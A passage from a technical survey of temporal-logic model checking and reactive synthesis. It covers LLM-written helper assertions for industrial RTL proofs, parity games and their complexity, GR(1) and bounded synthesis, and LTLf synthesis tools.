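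### Production chips and helpers written by language models

Verification takes 60 per cent of the time of the median chip project, according to figures that Giacobbe and colleagues cite, and model checking is an established part of verification. In *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions*, Ding, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe how NVIDIA used model checking in a project with the University of California, Los Angeles. They took 343 hard properties that human experts had written for final approval of industrial GPU and CPU designs of up to 118,900 lines of code. All were safety properties. Even the absence of deadlock and fair scheduling were written as deadlines, like the arbiter's bounded formula.

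The commercial checker Jasper returns one of three results: proven, falsified, or undetermined, which means it found no violation within some number of cycles. On its own, Jasper could not complete the proofs for any of the ten production tasks in the speed comparison within 12 hours. Experienced engineers can spend months writing helper properties for such cases. Ding and colleagues had a language-model agent write the helpers, and with them Jasper proved every property in each of the ten tasks in 1.6 to 21 minutes. The proofs for one CPU component needed 994 helpers.

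The full benchmark added 244 properties from open-source designs. With the model GPT-6.1-sol and a four-hour limit for most tasks, the new method proved 80.5 per cent of the properties, averaged over 13 design families. The same model in an ordinary coding agent proved 36.4 per cent, and Jasper alone proved 3.2 per cent. Much of the gain came from showing the agent a particular kind of induction failure. An induction check can assume that P holds in several consecutive states instead of one, which removes many false alarms. But if unreachable states that all satisfy P form a loop with an exit to a violation, the check fails however many states it assumes, and only another helper can exclude the loop. Searching directly for these loops raised the average on the production designs from 36.7 to 74.2 per cent. On the three families of GPU memory hubs, between a third and a half of the properties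 remained undetermined.

A language model's mistakes can waste time but cannot make these proofs unsound, because Jasper has to prove every helper as well as the original property, and the procedure rejects any file that adds assumptions or alters the design. *Large Lemma Miners* (2025) had described this division of labour as a first step and left large designs and industrial trials for later.

Su and colleagues combined a language model with IC3 to check whether three small processors obey the RISC-V instruction set. Conventional tools left 76 of 222 checks unsolved after five hours. The combination proved all 43 of the unsolved checks for NERV and PicoRV32, though one proof ran past the time limit. It proved none of the 33 for SERV, which processes its data one bit at a time. A wrong helper for SERV may fail only after about 100 cycles, which is too deep for bounded model checking to expose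 quickly.

The approach also works outside hardware. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) reports inductive properties for all 29 protocols in its benchmark, with proofs that cover any number of participants.

### Learned certificates for liveness

Helper properties of this kind prove safety. A liveness proof also needs a ranking function, which measures progress by assigning a number to each reachable pair in the product of the model and the automaton for ¬φ. The number never rises, and it falls at every step that leaves an accepting state. It cannot fall forever, so no run visits accepting states infinitely often.

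*Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) illustrates this with a counter that starts at 0. Proposition a is true while the count is below 60, b is true at 60, and the formula is a U b. The automaton for the negation stays in an accepting state while it waits for b. A rank equal to 61 minus the count, which falls from 61 at count 0 to 1 at count 60, proves that the wait ends.

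Their tool represents the ranking function and the invariant together as a small neural network. One solver fits the network to sample steps, and another checks whether the required conditions hold for all states. Any step that violates them becomes a new sample. Once the check succeeds, the proof is as sound as any other, regardless of how the network was found. The table shows how many tasks this tool and three established symbolic model checkers each finished within five hours.

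| Type of property | Tasks | Neural certificate | nuXmv | rIC3 | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 206 | 190 | 206 | 196 | 206 |
| Liveness | 219 | 192 | 180 | 110 | 78 |
| Both combined | 209 | 172 | 154 | 129 | 96 |

The learned certificates help with liveness, where IC3 is weak, but not with plain safety. All 634 tasks are variants of 11 textbook-level designs, so the results are weak evidence of how the certificates would perform on production chips.

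### The model and the device

A positive result proves that the model satisfies the formula, provided that the checker works correctly. According to the HWMCC (2024) results page, one medal-winning tool in that year's hardware competition gave inconsistent verdicts. A certificate, such as an inductive property or a ranking function, removes most of this worry because a separate program can check it easily, even if it was hard to find. In *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition*, Froleyks, Yu and colleagues found that competing tools could produce compact certificates that took little extra time to check.

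No certificate shows that the model matches the device. In the RISC-V proofs, for example, multiplication and division are so hard for SAT solvers that the test framework offers a version that replaces them with simple bitwise operations. The proofs for PicoRV32's multiply and divide instructions use this version, and attempts with real arithmetic ran out of time. These proofs show that the processor handles operands and results correctly, but not that it multiplies or divides correctly.

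The effect of simplifying a model depends on whether the simplification adds or removes traces. If the model has every trace of the device and some extra ones, a formula that holds for the model also holds for the device, but a counterexample may be a false alarm. If the model lacks some of the device's traces, a counterexample may be real, but a formula that holds for the model may still fail on the missing traces. For example, a model of the arbiter might omit a reset in mid-operation or a register bit flipped by radiation. A formula can also hold trivially, for instance because an error in the model prevents client 2 from ever requesting.

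In chip design, the gap between the model and the real system is relatively narrow, because the checker reads the same source code that other tools turn into the circuit. For a robot, somebody has to write a separate model of the motors, sensors and surroundings. For an agent built on a language model, the formal model has to cover whatever the language model might do and how each tool it calls will respond. Dantas and colleagues list inaccurate formal models among the weak points of verification for such agents.

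## How is a controller built from a formula?

Synthesis starts with only a formula and the division of its propositions into inputs and outputs, whereas model checking also needs a design to check. In 1957, Alonzo Church posed the problem of finding a circuit whose outputs satisfy a given logical specification for every infinite sequence of inputs, or establishing that there is none. The early solutions used specifications written in S1S, a logic that quantifies over steps and sets of steps. In S1S, the arbiter's unbounded response formula for client 1 is ∀x. R1(x) → ∃y. y ≥ x ∧ G1(y).

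In 1969, Büchi and Landweber solved the problem by treating it as an infinite game between the system and its environment. Rabin solved it the same year by representing a controller as an infinite tree, in which each branch is an input sequence and each node carries the output at that point. He invented automata that read whole trees, so a specification has a controller exactly when its automaton accepts some tree.

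Both methods begin by translating the formula into an automaton. As Finkbeiner explains in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, each negation in an S1S formula can make the automaton exponentially larger, so its size can reach a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the formula. In his 1974 thesis, Larry Stockmeyer called any search for an efficient algorithm "foredoomed". LTL reduces the growth to two exponentials, and in 1989 Pnueli and Roni Rosner took up Church's problem for LTL. They also had a practical reason, since some specifications are impossible to implement and an engineer would like to know that before trying to verify a design against one.

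### Satisfiable but not realizable

A formula is satisfiable if some trace satisfies it, and realizable if some system satisfies it whatever the inputs are. The formula G(g ↔ X r) requires the output g to be true exactly when the input r is true at the next step. It is satisfiable, since it holds on the trace where both are always true, but it is not realizable, because the environment can always set r at the next step to the opposite of g's current value.

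Realizability also depends on whether the controller chooses its output before or after it reads the input in each step. A Mealy machine can satisfy G(g ↔ r) by copying the input r to the output g, but a Moore machine cannot, because its output depends only on its current state and g is therefore fixed before r is read.

In the game of Büchi and Landweber, each round is one step of the trace. The environment chooses the inputs, the system responds with outputs, and the system wins if the resulting infinite trace satisfies the formula. A strategy for the system maps each history of inputs to an output, so a winning strategy is a correct controller. One of the two players always has a winning strategy that needs only finite memory. If the formula is unrealizable, the environment therefore has a strategy that defeats every controller, which can help an engineer find the mistake in the formula.

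### The arbiter as a safety game

For a safety property, the system wins by never entering a forbidden state. The arbiter with the one-step deadline gives a small example. The only thing worth remembering from the past is which clients are due, meaning that they requested at the previous step, got no grant then and must get one now. A state of the game is therefore a set D of due clients, and the game starts at ∅. In each round:

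1. The environment picks a set R of requesting clients.
2. The system picks a set G of clients to grant. G may contain at most one client and must contain every client in D.
3. The next state is R with the clients in G removed.

A state with two or more due clients is lost, because the system has no legal grant there. Other states may be lost because the environment can force the play into such a state later. An algorithm finds them by elimination:

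```
W := all states with at most one due client
repeat
    remove from W every state D for which some R
    leaves no legal G whose next state is in W
until nothing changes
```

When the loop ends, W is the winning region, the set of states from which the system can win whatever the environment does. The loop always ends because there are finitely many states, and a careful implementation takes time linear in the size of the game graph. The system chooses G after seeing R, so it needs an answer to every R but may choose a different G for each.

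With two clients, W starts with the states ∅, {1} and {2}, and the loop removes none of them. The table lists the moves that keep the play inside W. The moves for state {2}, and for a request by client 2 alone in state ∅, follow by swapping the two clients.

| Due clients | Requests | Grant | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | none | none, 1 or 2 | ∅ |
| ∅ | 1 | 1 | ∅ |
| ∅ | 1 | none or 2 | {1} |
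| ∅ | 1 and 2 | 1 | {2} |
| ∅ | 1 and 2 | 2 | {1} |
| {1} | none, or 1 | 1 | ∅ |
| {1} | 2, or 1 and 2 | 1 | {2} |

Any controller that keeps to these moves satisfies the specification. One such controller is the machine described earlier, which alternates grants and ignores requests. It keeps to the allowed moves because after a grant to client 1, only client 2 can be due, and the next grant goes to client 2 anyway.

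With three clients, W starts with the states ∅, {1}, {2} and {3}. If all three clients request, a single grant leaves two of them due, whatever the previous state, so the first pass of the loop empties W. The environment wins by keeping all three requests on at every step, and every controller breaks a rule by step 1.

The three-client arbiter becomes realizable if the deadline is two steps. With n clients, the deadline must be at least n − 1 steps. Granting to each client in turn meets this deadline, and no shorter one can be met when all n request at once. But each state must then record how many steps each client has left. With ten clients and a deadline of nine steps, there are ten possibilities per client and up to 10^10 states, so even a linear-time algorithm can be slow.

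### The controller nobody wanted

The alternating controller also satisfies the unbounded specification. Finkbeiner draws a five-state Moore machine for that specification that answers every request, then remarks that alternating would be much simpler. A synthesis tool designed to find small controllers would tend to return the alternating one, since both satisfy the specification.

To forbid unrequested grants to client 1, one can add

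(¬g1 W r1) ∧ G(g1 → X(¬g1 W r1)),

which allows no grant before the first request, and after each grant no other until client 1 requests again. With the one-step deadline, the game needs no new states for this rule. A client has an unanswered request exactly when it is in D or R, so the system simply loses the moves that grant to anyone else. Choosing client 1 when both request in state ∅, and never keeping a client waiting without cause, gives a Mealy machine with three states:

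- In ∅, grant to the requesting client if there is one. If both request, grant to client 1 and go to {2}.
- In {1}, grant to client 1. Go to {2} if client 2 requests, and otherwise to ∅.
- In {2}, grant to client 2. Go to {1} if client 1 requests, and otherwise to ∅.

This machine is probably closer to what the engineer wanted. The first specification already permitted it, and the winning region has not changed.

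### Assumptions and guarantees

Someone who needs three clients and a one-step deadline can try to restrict the environment instead. The specification then has the form A → G, where A is an assumption about the environment's behavior and G is the guarantee that the system must satisfy if A holds.

Suppose A requires that no two clients ever request in the same step, and G contains mutual exclusion and the three deadlines. The environment can add at most one client per step, so the controller can grant to each client as it requests, and A → G is realizable. The weaker assumption that the three clients never all request in the same step is not enough. In state {1}, requests by clients 2 and 3 leave both of them due at the next step. In state ∅, the controller can handle any two requests, but this leads to a state with one due client, from which the environment wins.

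An assumption can also make the prediction formula realizable. If the input always alternates, G(r ↔ X ¬r), then the current input determines the next one, and the system can output g whenever r is false.

Some assumptions are liveness properties, for instance that a client holding the bus eventually releases it. Without such an assumption, no controller could guarantee that a second client gets the bus. Assumptions and guarantees that something happens infinitely often form the core of GR(1), a restricted class of specifications for which synthesis takes much less computation.

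The drawback of the implication is that it is true on every trace that violates A, so after two requests arrive simultaneously even once, the three-client arbiter may issue all its grants at once, forever. If A mentions outputs, a controller may also be able to satisfy the formula by making the environment violate A.

### From LTL to a parity game

The arbiter's states came from thinking about deadlines. For an arbitrary LTL formula, the states come from an automaton, and the standard route is:

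1. Translate the formula into a Büchi automaton, as in model checking but without negating it first.
2. Convert it into a deterministic parity automaton. This has exactly one move for each state and trace element, and a number on each state. It accepts a trace if the largest number it sees infinitely often is even. (Some authors use the smallest number, which makes no real difference.)
3. Turn the automaton into a game. In automaton state q, the environment picks an input set x, the system picks an output set y, and the automaton reads x ∪ y and moves to its next state. The system wins if the largest number seen infinitely often is even.
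4. Solve this parity game by computing the winning region and a winning strategy.
5. If the initial state is in the region, read off the controller.

A parity automaton accepts a trace if the largest number it visits infinitely often is even. For example, the formula G F s → G F a from the smoke-alarm table says that if smoke keeps coming back forever, so does the alarm. An automaton for this formula visits 2 when the alarm sounds, 1 when there is smoke but no alarm, and 0 when there is neither. If the alarm sounds infinitely often, the largest recurring number is 2 and the automaton accepts. If the alarm sounds only finitely often but smoke keeps coming back, the largest recurring number is 1 and the automaton rejects. If both stop, only 0 recurs and the automaton accepts. Three states are enough, one for each kind of step.

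In a parity game, the winner always has a strategy that depends only on the current position, so the controller can use the automaton's states inside the winning region as its own. In state q on input x, it outputs the y that the strategy chooses and follows the automaton to the next state. A circuit can store the current state as a binary number in registers, so a thousand states take ten registers plus the logic that computes the outputs and the next state's number.

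A robot's specification usually comes with a map or some other model of what can happen next. The same method works if one combines the automaton with that model. The product of a game graph and a deterministic parity automaton is a game with a parity objective, as *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) notes.

### Why the automaton must be deterministic

The model checker in the previous section could use an automaton with a choice of moves because it searched for a bad trace and a run together, so it could pick each move to suit the rest of the trace. A controller has to act without knowing which inputs will come later, so it can't rely on choices that depend on them.

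The formula G F r1 ∨ F G ¬r1 says that client 1 either requests infinitely often or eventually stops for good. Every trace satisfies it, so every controller does. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton can recognise it by guessing at the start which of the two will happen and, if it guesses that the requests will stop, guessing later when they have stopped. If the system had to make these guesses during the game, the environment could prove them wrong by sending no requests when the system guesses that they will go on forever, or by sending another when it guesses that they have stopped. The system would then lose, even though no play can violate the formula. Letting the environment make the guesses would not help, because it would guess wrong on purpose.

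With a deterministic automaton, the players' moves alone settle the outcome. The automaton needs a stronger acceptance condition than Büchi's, because deterministic Büchi automata cannot recognise some LTL properties, such as a request by client 2 going unanswered forever. Robert McNaughton showed in 1966 that deterministic automata with a richer condition can recognise all of them. In 1988, Shmuel Safra found a way to convert a nondeterministic Büchi automaton with m states into a deterministic automaton with at most 2^O(m log m) states. Max Michel showed that this growth rate is unavoidable in general. Nir Piterman later adapted the conversion to produce parity automata.

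### Two exponentials

A Büchi automaton for a formula of length n can require a number of states exponential in n. Making the automaton deterministic can add a second exponential, for up to 2^(2^O(n)) states.

One might hope that a cleverer route would avoid this, but some short formulas really do need enormous controllers. Suppose the environment sends any number of n-bit words, one bit per step, on an input b. Input s marks the start of each word, and a different input f, which the environment raises only once, marks the start of the last. The system must then answer whether the last word occurred among the earlier ones. With X^i for i nested copies of X, the condition that it did is

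F(s ∧ ⋀ᵢ (X^i b ↔ F(f ∧ X^i b))), for i from 1 to n,

and its length grows only with the square of n. When f arrives, the controller must know exactly which words it has seen. If two different sets of words had led it to the same state, the environment could send a word that belongs to only one of them, and the controller would give the same answer in both cases. There are 2^n words and so 2^(2^n) sets. For n = 5 the controller needs 2^32 states, over four billion. A circuit can store them in 32 registers, one for each possible word, but for n = 20 it would need over a million registers.

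Pnueli and Rosner showed that deciding whether an LTL formula is realizable is 2EXPTIME-complete. The problem can be solved in doubly exponential time, and it is as hard as any other problem that can. Some of those problems provably have no single-exponential algorithm, so this one has none either. This bound is for the worst formulas, and the arbiter's game had only four states. The next section covers methods such as bounded synthesis, which looks for small controllers first.

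All of this also assumes that one controller sees every input. If several processes must cooperate and each sees only some of the inputs, no algorithm can decide realizability in general. Pnueli and Rosner found that this holds even for two independent processes.

### Are parity games easy?

No polynomial-time algorithm is known for solving the parity game, even though the problem is in both NP and co-NP, which usually suggests that one exists. It is in both classes because whichever player wins has a winning strategy, which is a short certificate that another program can check in polynomial time. Emerson and Jutla asked for a polynomial-time algorithm in 1991. For a long time the best algorithms were exponential, then somewhat better than exponential. In 2017, Calude, Jain and colleagues found an algorithm that takes quasipolynomial time, about N^O(log d) for a game with N nodes and d different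 numbers.

In November 2025, van der Heijden, in *Attractors Is All You Need*, presented an algorithm that runs in time O(N²(N + M)), where M is the number of moves in the game. It does not work. It gives the wrong winner on the following game, in which the smallest number seen infinitely often decides, as it does throughout that paper:

```
node   number   moves to
a      2        b
b      1        a or c   (player Even chooses)
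c      0        d
d      3        e
e      3        d
```

Every play ends up alternating between a and b, where the smallest number is 1, or between d and e, where it is 3, so Odd wins from every node. The algorithm first looks for nodes that Even wins. It lists b as harmless, despite the 1, because Even can move from there to c, which has the smaller even number 0. It then discards c, since play from c stays between d and e, but it leaves b on the list and wrongly awards a and b to Even. The paper does not seem to have persuaded specialists. Eleven months later, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) still gave quasipolynomial time as the known bound for parity games.

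By then OpenAI had released a large set of AI-written mathematics. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an October catalogue of that work, lists quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. In a mean-payoff game each move earns a reward, and one player tries to maximise the long-run average while the other tries to minimise it. A stochastic game adds nodes where chance picks the move. The quasipolynomial bound for plain parity games was already nine years old, so the advance was in the harder mean-payoff and stochastic games. Soleymani and Farina reached similar bounds at about the same time by another method.

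On November 24, 2026, OpenAI followed with a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the problem of maximising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that earlier polynomial-time methods may perform more arithmetic operations when the numbers in the problem have more digits, whereas the count for a strongly polynomial method depends only on how many numbers there are.

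This matters for parity games because a reduction known since the 2000s turns them into linear programs of modest size, but with coefficients that can have exponentially many digits. These coefficients made the reduction useless with older methods. The new method solves a parity game through this reduction in polynomially many arithmetic operations, but each operation can take exponential time because the numbers are so long. The linear-programming result therefore does not by itself give a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games on an ordinary computer.

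Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) took a more direct route in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, applying a search procedure from OpenAI's proof to games. Their algorithm keeps a strategy for each player, computes the payoff that each strategy guarantees, and improves both strategies until the two guarantees meet. Every round at least halves the largest gap between the guarantees. The possible nonzero gaps fall into polynomially many bands of magnitude, and the gap can be halved only polynomially many times within each band, so it reaches zero after polynomially many rounds. They proved that for games without chance nodes, the whole computation takes polynomial time and uses numbers of polynomial length.

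They do not mention parity games, but an old reduction turns those into games with average rewards. In a parity game with N nodes, each visit to a node with number p earns the reward (−N)^p, and Even tries to maximise the average. With 100 nodes, the reward is 100,000,000 for visiting a 4 and −1,000,000 for visiting a 3. When both players use strategies that depend only on the current node, the play settles into a cycle of at most 100 nodes, so a single 4 outweighs ninety-nine 3s. The average is positive exactly when the largest number on the cycle is even. The number of digits in each reward is roughly proportional to p, so the reduction takes polynomial time.

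Parity games therefore have a polynomial-time algorithm as of December 2026. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic games in which both players see everything, and parity games also reduce to these. In October, *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) still called polynomial time for mean-payoff games a major open question. The same paper notes that strategy iteration, a much older method, is remarkably fast in practice despite being exponential in the worst case. The new algorithm is unlikely to replace it as it stands, because the proof bounds the number of queries in one subroutine by roughly the sixtieth power of the number of nodes.

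Even with a practical polynomial-time solver, the automaton could still make the parity game very large. If the Büchi automaton for a formula has m states, the game can have 2^O(m log m) nodes and about m different numbers. The table shows how much computation each kind of solver would then need.

| Solver | Time for N nodes and d numbers | Time in terms of m |
|---|---|---|
| Early exponential | N^O(d) | 2^O(m² log m) |
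| Quasipolynomial (2017) | N^O(log d) | 2^O(m (log m)²) |
| Polynomial (2026) | N^O(1) | 2^O(m log m) |

Since m can itself be exponential in the length of the formula, all three are doubly exponential, so even the early algorithms were good enough for Pnueli and Rosner's upper bound. A deterministic automaton for the word-matching formula with n = 6 has at least 2^64 states before any solver starts.

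## How do practical methods avoid the worst-case cost of synthesis?

The doubly exponential cost comes from translating an arbitrary LTL formula into a complete deterministic automaton. Practical methods avoid that translation or do only part of it. GR(1) synthesis accepts only formulas of a certain form, and bounded synthesis searches only for small controllers. Guided exploration builds the automaton piece by piece and stops once it has determined whether the system or its environment wins the synthesis game. LTLf synthesis handles only tasks that end. Newer methods extend synthesis from true-or-false propositions to numbers, where the problem is undecidable in general.

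### GR(1)

GR(1) stands for generalized reactivity of rank 1. A GR(1) formula has the form

(G F p1 ∧ … ∧ G F pm) → (G F q1 ∧ … ∧ G F qn),

where each p and q is a combination of propositions without temporal operators. It requires that if every assumption p holds infinitely often, so does every guarantee q. The specification also has rules for single steps, which say which inputs and outputs are allowed next. They define the moves of the game, as mutual exclusion did for the arbiter.

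Many other properties fit this form if the designer adds extra variables. For G(r1 → F g1), a designer can add a bit w1 that is true while client 1 has an unanswered request, and then require G F ¬w1. More generally, *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) shows that any assumption or guarantee can be a deterministic Büchi automaton whose state becomes part of the game. The user supplies these automata in deterministic form, so the tool never has to determinize them.

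The algorithm uses an operation Pre. For a set of states S, Pre(S) contains the states from which the system can force the next state into S, whatever the environment does.

```
Z := all states
repeat
    for each guarantee q_j
        Y := no states
        repeat
            start := (q_j and Pre(Z)) or Pre(Y)
            Y := union, over all assumptions p_i, of the largest X
                 with X = start or (not p_i and Pre(X))
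        until Y stops growing
        Z := Y
until Z stops shrinking
```

Suppose that a client may keep the bus for as long as it likes, that the assumption is G F free, and that the guarantees are G F ¬w1 and G F ¬w2. The three nested sets then have these roles:

- X contains the states from which the system can either wait while the bus is busy or reach a state in "start". Waiting forever is acceptable, because the assumption is false if the bus is never free again.
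- Y contains the states from which the system can get client j served, provided the bus keeps becoming free. It grows outwards from the states where client j is not waiting.
- Z contains the states from which the system can do this for both clients again and again. It shrinks whenever some state turns out to be a dead end for one of them.

The final Z is the winning region. The controller stores which guarantee it is currently pursuing. It moves towards q1, then q2 and so on, and returns to q1 after qn.

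With N states, the computation takes on the order of m·n·N² symbolic steps, each of which applies Pre to a whole set of states. The factor is N² rather than the N³ of a naive implementation because the three loops can restart from earlier approximations. Since v Boolean variables give N = 2^v states, the number of steps is still exponential in v, but not doubly exponential.

In exchange, the designer can use only part of LTL. A guarantee must generally belong to the recurrence class, which excludes "the alarm eventually starts sounding and never stops". The designer also can't use a list of separate requirements of the form G F s_i → G F a_i.

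The step rules also change the meaning of the implication. Bloem and colleagues give an example in which the environment must keep x true and make x and y equal infinitely often, while the system must copy x to y and make y false infinitely often. The system cannot do both. Under a plain implication, it could still win by always setting y to the opposite of x, which breaks the copying rule but also makes the environment's assumption false. The GR(1) game requires the system to obey its step rules as long as the environment obeys its own, so the specification is unrealizable and the designer learns that something is wrong.

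### The AMBA bus arbiter

The best-known test of GR(1) is an arbiter for ARM's AMBA AHB bus, which connects up to 16 "masters", such as processor cores, to memory and other devices. A master can lock the bus or transfer data in bursts that the arbiter must not interrupt. Bloem and colleagues wrote the specification as four groups of assumptions and eleven groups of guarantees. One guarantee, that every master eventually gets the bus or stops requesting it, is not in ARM's standard, but without it an arbiter could satisfy the specification without ever giving a master the bus.

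Synthesis took a few seconds for two masters, about an hour and a half for ten and 21 hours for twelve. Deciding realizability took only a small part of that time, and the rest was spent building the strategy, mostly on reordering BDDs to keep them small. For one master, the resulting circuit was about as large as a handwritten one. For ten masters, it was about a hundred times larger, because the handwritten design hardly grows with the number of masters. The synthesized circuit was also too complicated to modify by hand.

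The specification was easier to work with than the circuit. Staff at ARM's help desk quickly found errors in a draft, and Bloem and colleagues doubted that they could have made the specification complete and consistent without the synthesis tool. They also noted that another group had written the same specification in a form that synthesizes more efficiently, so the running times depend partly on how the formulas are written.

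### From rooms and roads to a finite game

A robot moves through continuous space, so a designer must replace the physical system, called the plant, with a finite abstraction before using any of these methods. One way is to divide the floor into regions and use propositions such as "the robot is in region A". The abstraction includes a move from A to B only if a continuous controller can drive the robot from every point of A into B without entering another region. If a disturbance might push the robot into C instead, the abstraction includes both outcomes and lets the environment choose.

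GR(1) synthesis then determines which region the robot should visit next, and the continuous controllers move it there. Hadas Kress-Gazit, David Conner and colleagues used this combination to produce, among other things, controllers for cars that search for a parking space. The guarantee for the real robot depends on every continuous controller doing what the abstraction assumes. If the regions are too coarse, the abstraction may also omit moves that the robot could make, and a feasible task may come out as unrealizable. Finer regions reduce this problem but increase N.

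### Bounded synthesis

A formula with a huge deterministic automaton may still have a tiny controller. Bounded synthesis, which Sven Schewe and Bernd Finkbeiner introduced in 2007, fixes the number of controller states at k and looks for a correct Mealy machine of that size.

The method starts like model checking, by translating ¬φ into a Büchi automaton, with only a single exponential blowup in size. It then treats this automaton as a universal co-Büchi automaton for φ, which follows all possible moves at once and accepts a trace if every resulting run visits the marked states only finitely often. Because every run must meet this condition, there is no need to guess which one to follow, and the automaton need not be deterministic.

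A solver then has to fill in three tables: the machine's next states, its outputs, and a counter for each reachable pair of machine state and automaton state. The counter must never fall along a move, and it must rise on every move into a marked state. If some cycle contained a marked state, the counter would have to be larger than itself after one trip around the cycle, so no valid counter would exist. If no cycle contains a marked state, each pair's counter can be the largest number of marked states on any path to that pair. A solution therefore includes both a controller and a proof that it is correct.

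The arbiter with unbounded response shows how this works. In the earlier automaton for client 2's violations, the marked state is p1, where a request is still unanswered. With k = 1, the machine has a single state s and must respond to simultaneous requests the same way every time. If it grants to client 1, the pair (s, p1) can move to itself, so its counter would have to be greater than itself. Granting to client 2 causes the same problem for client 1. Granting to neither fails for both clients, and granting to both violates mutual exclusion. The solver therefore reports no solution.

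With k = 2, it can find the machine that keeps granting to one client until the other requests. The earlier check of this machine found no cycle through p1, so valid counters exist. For client 2, the counters are 0 for (a, p0) and (b, p0) and 1 for (b, p1). The counters for client 1 are similar.

Finkbeiner and Klein describe how to encode the constraints for a SAT solver, with the counters written in binary. The method also works with SMT solvers, which extend SAT solvers to theories such as integer arithmetic, and with solvers for quantified Boolean formulas. Quantified formulas are harder to solve in principle, but they make the constraints shorter and did better in experiments. Another variant, lazy synthesis, gives the solver only some of the constraints, model-checks the resulting machine, and adds constraints to exclude any error found.

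If the solver finds no controller with k states, the tool tries a larger k. The first controller it finds has the fewest possible states, but a failure shows only that no controller of that size exists. For an unrealizable formula, the search would continue up to a doubly exponential limit. A tool can avoid this by searching for a winning strategy for the environment at the same time, since one of the two players always has a finite winning strategy. The method is still of little use if the smallest controller is large, as it is for the word-matching formula.

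The machine with the fewest states may not be the one an engineer would choose. Finkbeiner and Klein also describe a method that minimises the number of cycles in the machine, to simplify its structure. For the arbiter, this would favour the machine that alternates grants and ignores requests. It has one cycle, whereas the machine that waits for the other client to request has three: a loop at each of its two states and the cycle between them.

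### Building only part of the automaton

Older methods for making an automaton deterministic produce states with no obvious meaning. The translation behind the tools Strix and SemML labels each state with the formula that remains to be satisfied. For φ = G(r1 → g1 ∨ X g1), it first separates what concerns the present step from what concerns later ones:

φ = (r1 → g1 ∨ X g1) ∧ X φ.

It then substitutes the inputs and outputs of the current step and keeps what is left.

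| Formula still to satisfy | Current step | Formula left for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| φ | r1 without g1 | g1 ∧ φ |
| φ | anything else | φ |
| g1 ∧ φ | g1 | φ |
| g1 ∧ φ | no g1 | false |

The label φ corresponds to the state "client 1 is not due", and g1 ∧ φ corresponds to "client 1 is due". We found these states in the previous section by thinking about deadlines.

For G F b, this is not enough, because the remaining formula is always G F b. The translation therefore also keeps the inner formula F b. Each time b occurs, it emits a signal and starts again with F b, so G F b is true if there are infinitely many signals. To handle all of LTL, the translation rewrites a formula as a combination of parts that deterministic Büchi automata can recognise. It then builds an automaton for each part and combines these automata into a parity automaton.

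The labels help here too. In F a ∧ G F b ∧ F G c, b and c don't matter until a occurs, because an infinite trace without a violates the formula anyway. Křetínský and colleagues show that using this fact avoids an extra bit of memory, which would have doubled the number of states.

A label contains everything needed to compute the next states, so a tool can build the automaton on demand, alternating between adding states and trying to solve the partial game. The system wins the full game if it can win the partial game with every unexplored state counted as a loss for the system. Likewise, the formula is unrealizable if the environment can win with every unexplored state counted as a loss for the environment. Otherwise, the tool adds more states.

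SemML uses machine learning to choose which moves to explore. Its models score possible moves by features of the labels, such as how easily a formula becomes true and which player controls it. For example, the system may have a choice between a move that leaves only the formula a and another that leaves a long, complicated formula. If a is an input, the environment can make it false at once, even though it looks easy to satisfy. An earlier version of SemML measured this kind of control separately. The 2026 version first removes the parts that the other player controls, assuming they turn out badly, and then scores what remains.

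SemML ranks all moves with a quick score, then compares the best eight in pairs, because comparing every pair would take too long when there are many moves. Křetínský and colleagues trained the models only on artificial formulas. A bad prediction can make the tool waste time on the wrong part of the game, but it cannot change the answer, because the game solver still determines who wins.

Guided exploration supports all of LTL, but it is not guaranteed to reduce the work, because in some games no small part determines the winner. The tool ltlsynt, part of the Spot library, instead uses highly optimised automaton constructions and quick checks for obvious strategies. SemML solved more problems in the 2025 synthesis competition than either ltlsynt or Strix.

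### Tasks that end

For an LTLf formula, the agent wins if it satisfies the formula on some finite trace, after which it can stop. An ordinary deterministic finite automaton (DFA) recognises the satisfying traces, so the agent only has to force a visit to an accepting state. This is a reachability game, and its winning region grows outwards from the set F of accepting states:

```
Win(0)    =  F
Win(i+1)  =  Win(i), together with every state q in which some output Y
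             leads to a state in Win(i) for every input X
```

Win(i) contains the states from which the agent can finish within i steps. In this version, the agent chooses its output before seeing the input. Solving the game takes time linear in the size of the DFA. The DFA is the bottleneck, because it can still be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. But DFAs are much easier to handle than parity automata, partly because a tool can quickly shrink any DFA to the smallest equivalent one.

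Some tools build the whole DFA from smaller ones, minimising as they go, and then solve the game backwards from F. Others build it forwards from the initial state while solving the game. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) combines the two for specifications that are conjunctions. Its tool, Cosy, first solves the game for each conjunct. If the agent cannot win one of these games, it cannot win the conjunction. Otherwise, Cosy merges each game's losing states into one, minimises the result and uses it to limit the search on the next conjunct.

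With 30 minutes for each problem, Cosy solved 3,149 of 3,380, and the next-best tool, Nike, solved 3,000. Most of this lead came from the 1,689 conjunctions, of which Cosy solved 1,590 and Nike 1,462. In 1,031 of Cosy's 1,590 successes, a single conjunct was already unrealizable, so Cosy never had to combine anything. On realizable conjunctions from the random and pattern-based sets, Nike solved slightly more, 391 to Cosy's 388. Most of the benchmark formulas are randomly generated, so Cosy's advantage may be different for specifications that people write.

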